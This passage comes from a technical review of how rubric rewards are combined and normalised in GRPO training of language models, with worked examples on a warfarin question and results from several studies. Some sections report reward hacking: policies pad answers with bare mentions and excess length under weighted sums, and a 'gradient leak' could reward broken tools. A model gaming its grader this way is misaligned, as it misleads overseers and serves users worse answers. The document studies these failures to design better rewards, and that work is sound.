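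Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but it cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 and made answers four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in text. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave all these scores. But when it and a second grader compared medical answers without a rubric, they also preferred the untrained model's, in 66% and 94% of pairs respectively.

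The researchers explain the decline by what each criterion pays. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $j$. With positive weights, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Raising any $p_j$ by 0.1 increases the reward by a tenth of that criterion's share of the total weight, whether the criterion asks for a correct triage decision or a reminder to drink water. If the two criteria have equal weights, these gains increase the reward equally, but the policy can already write the reminder and lacks the clinical reasoning needed for the triage decision. The researchers call this an argument about the objective and do not claim to prove where training ends up.

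GRPO's group sampling strengthens the argument. If a policy meets a criterion in 1% of its responses, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a success for the update to reinforce. For a criterion it meets half the time, 99% of groups contain both successes and failures.

### Criteria that must hold together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five *dimensions*. In clinical triage these follow the stages of the protocol: ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A dimension counts only if the response meets every criterion in it. Let $q_j$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $j$, which for a pitfall means avoiding the mistake, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

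$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{j \in I_k} q_j}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}, \qquad \tilde{w}_k = \sum_{j \in I_k} |w_j|$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$. The product is 1 only if every $q_j$ in the dimension is 1.

This changes how much the reward rises when the policy improves on a criterion. If the policy meets criteria independently of one another, the expected reward rises with the probability of meeting one criterion at a rate equal to the dimension's share of the total weight, multiplied by the probability of meeting all the others in that dimension. In a dimension of three criteria, the rate for one criterion is 81% of the dimension's share if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, and 4% if it meets each of them 20% of the time. Improving on an easy criterion therefore adds little reward when the policy usually fails the other criteria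 in its dimension.

In practice, a language model rewrites each dimension as a single description before training, and the grader returns one verdict on it. The training code does no multiplication. Each description ends with a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the response on that dimension regardless of what else it contains.

The researchers tested these incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the change in each reward, in points out of 100. Paraphrasing an answer raised each reward by about 1 point, so differences of that size mean little.

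| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Dimensions, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that dropped its key recommendation but mentioned one more item could score higher than before. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for bare mentions, and ProRubric's failure clauses penalized the needless test. The last row is less encouraging, because deleting the key recommendation lowered the score only slightly even under ProRubric. Many of the untrained model's answers had probably failed that dimension already, so the deletion could not lower their score on it any further.

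The training runs changed one thing at a time. The table gives averages over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Dimensions, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
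| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but restored almost none of the lost appropriateness. Combining the same criteria differently restored about a third of it, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the loss.

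The case for requiring every criterion is weaker. Partial credit within each dimension did as well as all-or-nothing credit. So did a single overall score for the whole checklist, the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had also found better than a sum. The researchers do not claim that the strict rule is better. None of the successful variants scores a criterion alone and adds it to a total. Putting everything in a single dimension has a drawback, since about two thirds of the sampled groups then had identical rewards.

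No variant came close to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up the scores for its dimensions, so it still rewards extra material, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters versus 3,000 for the untrained model. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers, without a rubric reward, reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric, but it lowered the score on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, by 5.7 points.

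Compensation also did less harm outside medicine. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, where a criterion may require a derivation that a passing mention cannot satisfy, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten dimensions recovered 7.5.

### Gates and vetoes

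A gate multiplies the weighted sum by a factor that falls to zero, or close to it, when a response fails an essential requirement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one in RLR3, a framework for training models that answer questions about images. Each criterion is either *essential* or *additional*. Programs check the criteria that they can, and a grader scores the rest 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the weighted sum multiplied by a mask:

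$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any essential score is below } 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential scores are at least } 0.5 \text{ but below } 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second mask sets the reward to zero for faults such as repetition loops and mixed languages.

The content mask sets the reward to 0 if two essential criteria are only half met, but not if just one is. An answer to the warfarin question that warned vaguely of bleeding and met every other criterion would earn 12.5 points out of 15, or 0.83. If its advice to ask the prescriber were also vague, the weighted sum would be 0.67, but the reward would be 0.

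Before applying the mask, RLR3 rescales the scores on each criterion within the group of responses. Programs often return scores that sit close together. A transcription with one wrong character and another with ten can both score above 0.9, so the criterion hardly separates them. If $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the group, each score $s_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{s}_i = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

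Here $\ell$ is 0 if the lowest score is below a threshold $\tau$ and 0.5 otherwise, while $u$ is 1 if the highest score is above $\tau$ and 0.5 otherwise. If all the scores are equal, they all become $u$ when above the threshold and $\ell$ otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, scores of 0.91, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 become 0.50, 0.71, 0.86 and 1. The limits stop the formula from raising a group of failures to full credit. If a grader gives only scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, this threshold leaves them unchanged, so the rescaling affects only graders that use finer scores.

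Because the mask uses the rescaled scores, whether a response passes can depend on the other responses in its group. In groups like the one above, a nearly perfect transcription that scores 0.96 on two essential criteria has two rescaled scores of 0.86. The mask counts both as half-met and sets the reward to zero. If 0.96 were the highest score in each group, both would become 1 and the transcription would pass. The mask can also pass a response that fails an essential criterion. If every response fails it, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, these are rescaled to 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the best response passes if it has no other half-met essential criterion. Applying the mask to the original scores would stop such failures from passing, but the transcription would then always get zero, because the mask counts any score of at least 0.5 but below 1 as half-met.

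Across three training sets, RLR3 raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training on final answers alone. RLR3 adds the rubric, the rescaling and the mask together, so this comparison cannot show how much the mask contributed.

A gate need not be all or nothing. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained a model that writes answers to search queries on RedNote, a Chinese content platform. They separate bottom-line requirements, such as factual grounding and correct format, from qualities such as richness and conciseness. With $m$ bottom-line scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the gate is a smoothed geometric mean:

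$$B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1 + \delta}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

The reward is $B$ multiplied by the weighted mean of the other scores. Without $\delta$, a single score of zero would make the product zero, and the gate would be extremely sensitive to small changes in scores near zero.

The root makes this gate weaker as the list of requirements grows. Complete failure on one requirement leaves 10% of the reward when there are two requirements, 46% when there are six, and 63% when there are ten. A developer who adds requirements to make the system safer therefore reduces the penalty for failing each one. Taking the lowest score, or the product without the root, would avoid this.

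Wu and colleagues compared their gate with a weighted sum of the same scores. The gated policy scored higher on factual grounding (0.984 against 0.971), format (0.993 against 0.973) and all four measures of the other qualities, but slightly lower on basic answer quality (0.988 against 0.991). The biggest gain, from 0.586 to 0.709, was in how well answers used the retrieved evidence, one of the qualities outside the gate. The reward system used for training also produced these scores, so part of the gain may reflect that system's biases. In a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, human experts preferred the gated policy's answers to those of several baselines.

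Gates usually penalize an omission, while a *veto* penalizes something that the response should not contain. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about images, using a mixture of a final-answer reward and a rubric reward that gives partial credit for each useful criterion met. If the grader confirms that a response commits one of the rubric's pitfalls, such as describing an object that is not in the image, the response loses both rewards. The policy cannot make up for a veto by doing well elsewhere, as it could if the rubric only subtracted points for mistakes.

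### Partial credit for broken outputs

A gate may fail if another part of the reward bypasses it. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) suspected this in a training run described in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*. Their policy wrote small software tools, each with a Python function and a schema specifying how other models should call it. The reward was the sum of a format check, the share of test questions answered correctly with the tool, and half of a grader's quality score.

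Some schemas named a function that the code did not contain, so nothing could call the tool. The program check gave these tools zero, but the grader's rule only halved the grader's score. If that score was 0.4 before halving, the broken tool would earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Tam and colleagues call this a *gradient leak*, because the policy could learn to raise the grader's score with tools that do not work.

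As they note, however, GRPO reinforces an output that earns 0.2 only when the group's average is below 0.2. In the seven training steps they report, the format and test parts of the reward alone averaged between 1.36 and 2.12. In a typical group, a tool that earned 0.2 would have been far below average, so the update would have discouraged it.

The leak matters in groups where nearly every tool is broken. If seven tools earn 0 and the eighth, also broken, earns 0.2, the eighth has a positive advantage. This helps if the grader gives higher scores to tools that are closer to working, but does harm if the grader is rewarding tidy code. Setting the grader's score to zero for every broken tool prevents the harm, but also removes any useful guidance when no tool works.

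The leak probably doesn't explain what happened in that run. The share of tools with a missing function fell from 23.4% to zero over five steps, then jumped to 13.5%. But the system stopped processing a broken tool before the grader scored it, so such tools should have received no reward. Another explanation from the researchers fits better. Code divided into several helper functions scored higher with the grader and also on the tests, because better-structured tools answered more questions. The policy kept adding helper functions until the function named in the schema disappeared. A gate on broken tools would not have prevented this, because the policy had learned the habit from rewards for working tools.

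They advise setting the grader's score to zero whenever the program check fails, or using the grader only to break ties among outputs that pass, and this advice is still reasonable. Dropping the grader altogether looks worse, since a version of their final system without it solved 67.8% of unseen tasks, compared with 78.3% for the full version.

### Tiers

Tiered rewards preserve some of the differences between outputs that a gate erases. Each stage of success has its own non-overlapping range of rewards. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tiered rewards to train a model that writes interactive web applications.

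| Stage reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong output format | 0 |
| Right format, errors in the source code | 0 |
| Valid code, but it fails when run | 0.1 |
| Runs, and is scored on the rubric | above 0.2, up to 1 |

In the top band the reward is

$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

where $P$ is the sum of the penalties for violated requirements, capped just below 1. The size of each penalty depends on how central the requirement is and how badly the application violates it. Penalties that add up to 0.4 give a reward of 0.68. An application that runs always outranks one that doesn't, however many features it lacks. The cap has a side effect: all applications whose penalties add up to 1 or more get the same reward, just above 0.2.

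The reward's band depends on whether the system infers from the source code that the application would run. If it wrongly infers that a working application would not run, the reward drops from somewhere in the top band to 0.1.

In the ablation, a policy trained with the tiers passed 33.0% of tasks on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of such applications. A policy rewarded only when it met every requirement passed 27.0%, hardly more than the 26.85% it passed before training. This is a strong result for partial credit, but Jin and colleagues compared the tiers with an all-or-nothing reward, not with a plain weighted sum, which might have brought the same gain.

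### Strict priority

Strict priority, also called *lexicographic* order, extends the idea of tiers by comparing two responses on the most important requirement first and moving to the next only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. A two-level version applies a program check first, then uses a grader to break ties among the outputs that pass.

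With yes-or-no verdicts, a weighted sum can reproduce the hierarchy's order exactly if each weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones. Weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 do this for five criteria, and the reward in DeepSeekMath-V2 does it for two terms, the proof's score and the self-assessment.

Under strict priority, lower criteria soon have almost no effect on the reward. With ten yes-or-no criteria, the last gets 1/1,023 of the total weight. Finer scores shrink the lower weights further, because each weight must be larger than the next by a factor equal to the number of possible scores, which is 11 for ratings from 0 to 10. Finer scores also make exact ties rare, so the lower criteria are seldom used to rank two answers. If one answer rates 7 on the first criterion and another rates 6, the rest are ignored, even though the same grader might reverse the two ratings on a second reading. Strict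 priority therefore suits requirements that a response clearly either meets or fails.

### The warfarin answers under each rule

The next table applies these rules to the four warfarin answers. The dimensions are safety (the warning and the advice to ask the prescriber), alternatives (the safer painkiller and non-drug measures) and layout. The tiers follow the pattern of the web applications. An answer scores 0 without the warning, 0.1 with the warning but without the advice, and $0.2 + 0.8(1-P)$ with both, where $P$ is the share of the remaining weight that the answer misses. Strict priority uses the weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, in the order of the rubric.

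| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Dimensions | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Gate on both essentials | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate on the warning only | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft gate on both essentials | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Tiers | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict priority, warning first | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The gate on both essentials removes the compensation, but it also gives B, C and D the same reward of zero. If the policy had produced only those three, it would learn nothing from the group. Such groups are likely early in training on hard prompts, when few responses meet every essential criterion.

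The soft gate gives all four answers different scores, but it ranks C above B, just as the weighted sum does. B and C each miss one essential criterion, so the gate reduces both scores by the same factor and the nonessential criteria determine their order. The dimensions have the same effect, because B's warning gets no credit without the advice. The soft gate also gives no reward to an answer that meets only the two essential criteria, because its other factor is then zero.

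B ranks above C only under the three rules that put the warning above the advice to ask the prescriber. The original rubric weights the two criteria equally, labelling both essential and giving each 5 points. Someone with medical knowledge has to rank the essential criteria before a hierarchical reward can apply the ranking, because no formula can determine which matters more.

### When the grader is wrong about an essential criterion

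The main objection to gates is that one wrong verdict can determine the whole reward. If the grader misses the warning in answer A, the weighted sum falls from 0.93 to 0.60, but the gated reward falls to zero, the same as for an answer that might kill the patient.

The risk of wrongly failing a response at the gate grows with the number of essential criteria. Suppose a grader recognises a satisfied criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A response that meets all the essential criteria then passes the gate 90% of the time with two criteria, 77% with five and 60% with ten.

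False passes also matter. The grader in the earlier example passed 95% of answers that warned of bleeding and 50% of those that did not. If it errs independently at those rates on both essential criteria and makes no errors on the others, the average rewards are as follows.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Gate on both essentials | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

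The gate still helps on average, widening the gap between A and C from 0.08 to 0.37 even with a grader that misses half of all omissions. A single reading is much less reliable. In nearly half of readings, the grader wrongly credits C with the warning and correctly notes its advice, so C earns 1.00, more than A can ever earn. A gets zero in about one reading in ten. Averaging several readings would reduce only the random variation. If the grader misreads a particular phrasing every time, the gate will reject every good answer that uses it, and the policy will learn to avoid that phrasing.

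A gate is therefore safest on criteria that graders judge well. Sharma and colleagues found that graders and people disagreed less about mandatory criteria than about other criteria. But in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, graders agreed no better than chance on whether advice in regulated fields was safe, and one of them failed most of the answers. With that grader, a gate on "the answer is safe" would have set most rewards to zero. "The answer warns of bleeding" is a better condition because a reader can point to the sentence that meets it.

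The importance labels can also be wrong. Language models write most training rubrics and label which criteria are essential. Gunjal and colleagues got slightly better results after removing the importance labels from their rubrics, so those labels may have carried little information. If a minor point is wrongly labelled essential, a response that misses it loses a few marks under a weighted sum but loses the whole reward under a gate.

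## From reward to policy update: ties, spacing and noise

A reward affects the policy only through the advantage that GRPO calculates from it. The calculation removes some differences between rewards and magnifies others, so two reward rules that look very different can produce the same update. Grader errors pass through the same calculation.

### What each rule teaches

Of the four warfarin answers, A meets every criterion except layout, B warns of bleeding but offers little else, C gives good general advice but omits the warning, and D meets only the layout criterion. The table shows their advantages under five of the rules from the previous section.

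| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +1.30 | −0.36 | +0.47 | −1.40 |
| Gate on both essentials | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Gate on the warning only | +1.57 | +0.17 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Tiers | +1.72 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Strict priority, warning first | +1.39 | +0.12 | −0.07 | −1.43 |

The weighted sum, as before, reinforces C and discourages B. The gate on both essentials reinforces answers like A and penalizes the other three equally, so every token in B becomes less probable, including its warning. The tiers rank B above C and D, but B still has a negative advantage because A raises the group's average so much.

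If the policy had not produced A, the rules would differ far more.

| Rule | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.09 | +1.18 | −1.27 |
| Gate on both essentials | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate on the warning only | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Tiers | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The weighted sum now strongly reinforces the dangerous answer, and the gate on both essentials provides no learning signal. The tiers reinforce the warning, as partial credit is meant to do. The gate on the warning reinforces it equally strongly, although B earns 0.10 under one of these two rules and 0.40 under the other.

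### Dividing by the standard deviation

The two rules agree because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, $h$ apart, and a share $p$ of the responses earns the higher one. The higher responses lie $(1-p)h$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $h\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap $h$ cancels, leaving advantages of

$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \quad\text{and}\quad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

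Rewards of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2 therefore produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 1, which are −1, −1, +1 and +1. In such a group, whether the half-finished outputs score 0.1 or 0.4 has no effect on the advantages.

The spacing between rewards matters once a group contains a third value. In the tiers for web applications, code that fails when run earns 0.1. If a group's rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, the third response has an advantage of −0.34. Had it earned 0.4, its advantage would be +0.42. A low middle tier reinforces near misses when the group contains nothing better but penalizes them once the policy starts to succeed, whereas a high one continues to reinforce them alongside full successes.

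The division also magnifies trivial differences. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 give the last response an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The gate produced the same advantages when it separated the one safe and complete answer from the rest. The update is just as large if the extra 0.02 came from a minor criterion or a grader's error. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator prevents this only if it is comparable to the standard deviation, about 0.009 here.

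Without the division, the last response's advantage would be 0.015, compared with 0.70 for answer A under the gate. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division for a related reason. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two algorithms while training a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports. With one overall score per report, GRPO led after the first pass through the data (38.6 against 36.0) and trailed after the second (32.1 against 37.4). With scores for each criterion, GRPO led after both passes, by 5.8 and 3.7 points. Advantages are usually smaller without the division, so Dr. GRPO may also have taken smaller steps. The comparison therefore does not show whether magnifying trivial score differences did any harm.

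### Graded against all-or-nothing rewards

If each response passes with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses earns identical pass-or-fail rewards with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.1$ and eight responses, this is 43%. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured how often it happens in practice in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions for a search system, changing only the reward between runs. Before training, the model wrote eight versions of each question. For each reward, they counted the groups whose scores were not all the same. The last column shows how often the trained model's query returned a passage containing the answer in the top three results.

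| Reward | Groups with any variation | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Success or failure | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| A few bands of retrieval success | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded score plus expert rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

The formula assumes one success rate for all questions, but ties were much more common than it predicts because versions of the same question mostly succeeded or failed together. In 18% of groups, all eight earned zero, so if both figures describe similar samples, all eight succeeded in about three quarters of groups. A graded score can still separate those successes by how high the answer appears in the results.

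The graded retrieval score beat the pass-or-fail reward by four points, but it only brought the model back to the level of the unaltered question, possibly because the score included a factor for keeping the question's own words and names, so a policy could do well by changing very little. The rubric, which Bansal and colleagues distilled from experts' comments on about 100 rewrites, added another two points while barely changing the share of groups whose rewards varied. So although more variation gives GRPO more to learn from, what the policy learns depends on what the reward measures.

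In other studies, the value of partial credit has depended on how much information all-or-nothing scoring discarded. Tiered scores clearly worked better than all-or-nothing scores for Jin and colleagues' web applications, where few outputs could meet every criterion. In ProRubric, giving partial credit within each dimension made no difference, perhaps because scoring several dimensions already separated the responses.

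Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a hard gate with weighted sums more directly in *Focal Reward*. They trained three models on the same rubrics and averaged their scores on six benchmarks of chat, writing, emotional understanding, science and health.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
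| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

The gate scored three to five points lower on average than either weighted sum. However, these benchmarks mostly measure general quality and do not show how often each policy broke an essential requirement, which is the failure a gate is meant to prevent.

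Focal Reward keeps the sum but changes its weights during training. It estimates how fully the group's best responses satisfy each criterion, as a number $P$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly $(1-P)^2$. A criterion with $P = 0.5$ counts 25 times as much, relative to its original weight, as one with $P = 0.9$. This shifts the reward toward criteria the policy still meets poorly, but a criterion that the grader cannot judge would also look unsatisfied and gain weight.

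In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) built graded rewards from yes-or-no verdicts to keep some variation in each group. Accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples rose from 36.2% to 50.2%. Because this gain is over the untrained model, it is stronger evidence for rubric training in general than for graded rewards.

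### How wrong verdicts shrink the signal

Suppose one yes-or-no criterion makes up the whole reward. A response that meets it earns 1 with a probability equal to the grader's true positive rate. A response that does not meet it earns 1 whenever the grader wrongly passes it, which happens with a probability of 1 minus the true negative rate. The expected gap between the two is

$$J = \text{TPR} - (1 - \text{TNR}) = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

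Statisticians call this quantity *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the criterion. The example grader that passes 95% of answers with the bleeding warning and 50% of those without it has a $J$ of 0.45.

In a weighted sum, errors of this kind effectively multiply a criterion's weight by its $J$. The warning's 5 points become 2.25, while a layout criterion that the grader judges perfectly keeps its full point. Answer A leads C by the warning's points minus the layout point, so its lead falls from 4 points out of 15 to 1.25, which is the gap of 0.08 found in the previous section.

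*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out what such errors do to GRPO when the reward is simply right or wrong. If the grader passes a share $q$ of all responses, the expected difference in advantage between good and bad responses is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

When half the answers contain the warning, a perfect grader produces a difference of 2. The example grader passes 72.5% of answers, so its difference is 0.45/0.447, or about 1. The policy still moves in the right direction, but half as strongly. When $J = 0$, the expected update is zero, and when $J$ is negative, the policy learns the opposite of what the developer intended.

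If the error rates are known, a developer can recover the correct expected reward by subtracting the false-pass rate from each verdict and dividing by $J$. For a single criterion this has no effect in GRPO, because shifting and scaling every reward by the same constants leaves normalised advantages unchanged. It can matter when several criteria have different error rates, or when the rates vary between types of prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applies a correction to mathematics, where rule-based checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model rechecks rejected answers on "appeal", and the rate of successful appeals is used to estimate the checker's false-negative rate.

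Another approach reduces the influence of groups in which nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail. In a group of eight with one success, that success has an advantage of +2.65, so a single false pass can dominate the update. The method in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) assumes a rate of wrong rewards and weights groups accordingly. At an assumed 15%, groups of eight with exactly one or seven successes get no weight. Eight wrong answers would produce 1.2 false passes on average at that rate, so a lone success is weak evidence. At an assumed 10%, a mathematics model rose from 49% to 54% accuracy within 50 steps, while ordinary GRPO levelled off at 51 to 52%. The improved run later dipped for a while. The 15% setting also discards real first successes on hard prompts, which may be the most useful responses in the batch.

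All these calculations assume that the grader's errors depend only on whether the response meets the criterion. Suppose instead that the example grader wrongly passes 30% of short answers without the warning and 70% of long ones. If the two lengths are equally common, its overall true negative rate is still 50% and its $J$ still 0.45, so these overall figures don't show the effect of length. But a policy that omits the warning can raise its expected reward by 0.40 by switching from short answers to long ones, and adding the warning to a long answer then gains only 0.25.

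### Comparing the spread of rewards with the noise

For rewards on a continuous scale, the relevant comparison is between how much responses truly differ and how much the grader's scores vary by accident. Take a response whose true reward is one standard deviation, $s$, above its group's mean, and let the grader add independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtracting the group's mean leaves an error with variance $\sigma^2(1 - 1/G)$, so the advantage has the correct sign with probability

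$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In groups of eight, this is 98% when the true spread is twice the noise, 86% when they are equal and 70% when the spread is half the noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of calculation for graders that weigh the interests of different groups of people. The weighting adds most noise where those interests diverge most, so the advantages are least trustworthy on the hardest trade-offs.

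*Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, treats learning as unreliable when the ratio of true variance to noise variance falls below 1. The figures above suggest that reliability declines gradually through that point. More training data can also partly make up for purely random errors.

Three of the six components of the system's reward are nearly free of random variation, and combining all six reduces the noise from about 0.10 for a single language-model score to about 0.03. This helps only if the steady components distinguish between the responses, because giving a noisy score a third of the weight cuts its useful signal to a third as well. The system stores each score and reuses it whenever the same text recurs, which makes rewards repeatable but also preserves any error in the first score.

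A developer can measure the two quantities before training. One way is to have the grader score several different responses and then score one of them repeatedly. The first set of scores varies because of both true differences and noise, the second because of noise alone. If eight answers to one prompt have scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeated scores of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.06, the true spread is about

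$$\sqrt{0.10^2 - 0.06^2} = 0.08$$

because independent variances add. A second grader with a spread of 0.20 and repeat variation of 0.19 looks more discriminating at first, but its true spread is only 0.06, a third of its noise. The responses must come from the same prompt, since differences between easy and hard prompts disappear when GRPO subtracts the mean.

The test does not detect bias. A grader that scored answers purely by length would pass easily, because its scores would vary widely between answers but not change when the same answer was graded again. The test can rule out a grader whose scores are mostly noise, but graders that pass still need to be checked against experts.

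### Equal weights, unequal influence

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied a distortion that appears even when a grader usually recognises which criteria a response meets. They scored each criterion as the grader's log-probability of "yes" minus its log-probability of "no", so a confident verdict counts for more than a hesitant one. A criterion's *reward gain* is the average score on that criterion for responses that meet it, minus the average for those that do not. A criterion that the grader judges confidently has a large gain, so it influences the total more than others with the same assigned weight. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, the gain equals Youden's index.

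The gains varied considerably. With Mistral-7B as the grader, yes-or-no gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Part of that variation is chance, because the researchers calculate gains within each group of candidates.

They then split the reward difference between two responses into three parts. The first is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. The second comes from the inequality of gains, and the third from how far individual scores stray from their criterion's typical values. Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 4 for the bleeding warning, 4 for the advice to ask the prescriber and 10 for layout. One answer meets the first two and another meets only the third. With an average gain of 6, the first part favours the better answer by 6/3, or 2 points. But the second part is

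$$\frac{(4-6) + (4-6) - (10-6)}{3} = -2.67$$

and, ignoring the third part, the tidy answer without a warning wins by 0.67.

In the experiments, the grader correctly ordered 99.0% of pairs when unequal gains favoured the response that met more criteria, and 86.4% when they favoured the other response. Trying to fix this by rescaling every criterion to the same gain usually made the rankings worse, even with the true labels available. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This rescaling, which is another form of the correction for known error rates, magnifies the random part of a score when it divides by a small gain, so the criteria that the grader judges worst become the noisiest parts of the reward.

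Fan and colleagues instead estimate typical low and high scores from the current group and clip scores outside that range. If clipping limited all three gains in the example to 4, the better answer would win by 1.33. Of the methods they compared, this one ranked responses best and, when used as a GRPO reward, led to the highest score on the writing benchmark WritingBench.

Their results also favour graded scores over yes-or-no verdicts. Converting the scores to yes or no cut the share of perfectly ranked groups on the first dataset from 75.3% to 31.4%. This measure exaggerates the loss because it counts any tie between unequal responses as a failure, but a grader's intermediate scores evidently carry information about quality.

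### Tournaments and ranks

A grader that compares responses with one another doesn't need a calibrated scale. In Tournament-GRPO, the policy writes eight reports for a prompt, and the grader reads small sets of them together with the rubric. The winners of each set receive a point and advance to the next round. After several tournaments with newly shuffled sets, the system rescales each report's total to between 0 and 1 and adds a reward for correct formatting.

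One knockout tournament between pairs takes seven comparisons and leaves the eight reports with 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. If all have the right format, their advantages are +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 twice and −0.83 four times. The second-best report gets −0.83 if it meets the best one in the first round. Repeating the tournament with new draws reduces the role of luck, but four tournaments take 28 comparisons, as many as comparing every pair once. A tournament that compares four reports at a time and advances two from each set takes only three calls.

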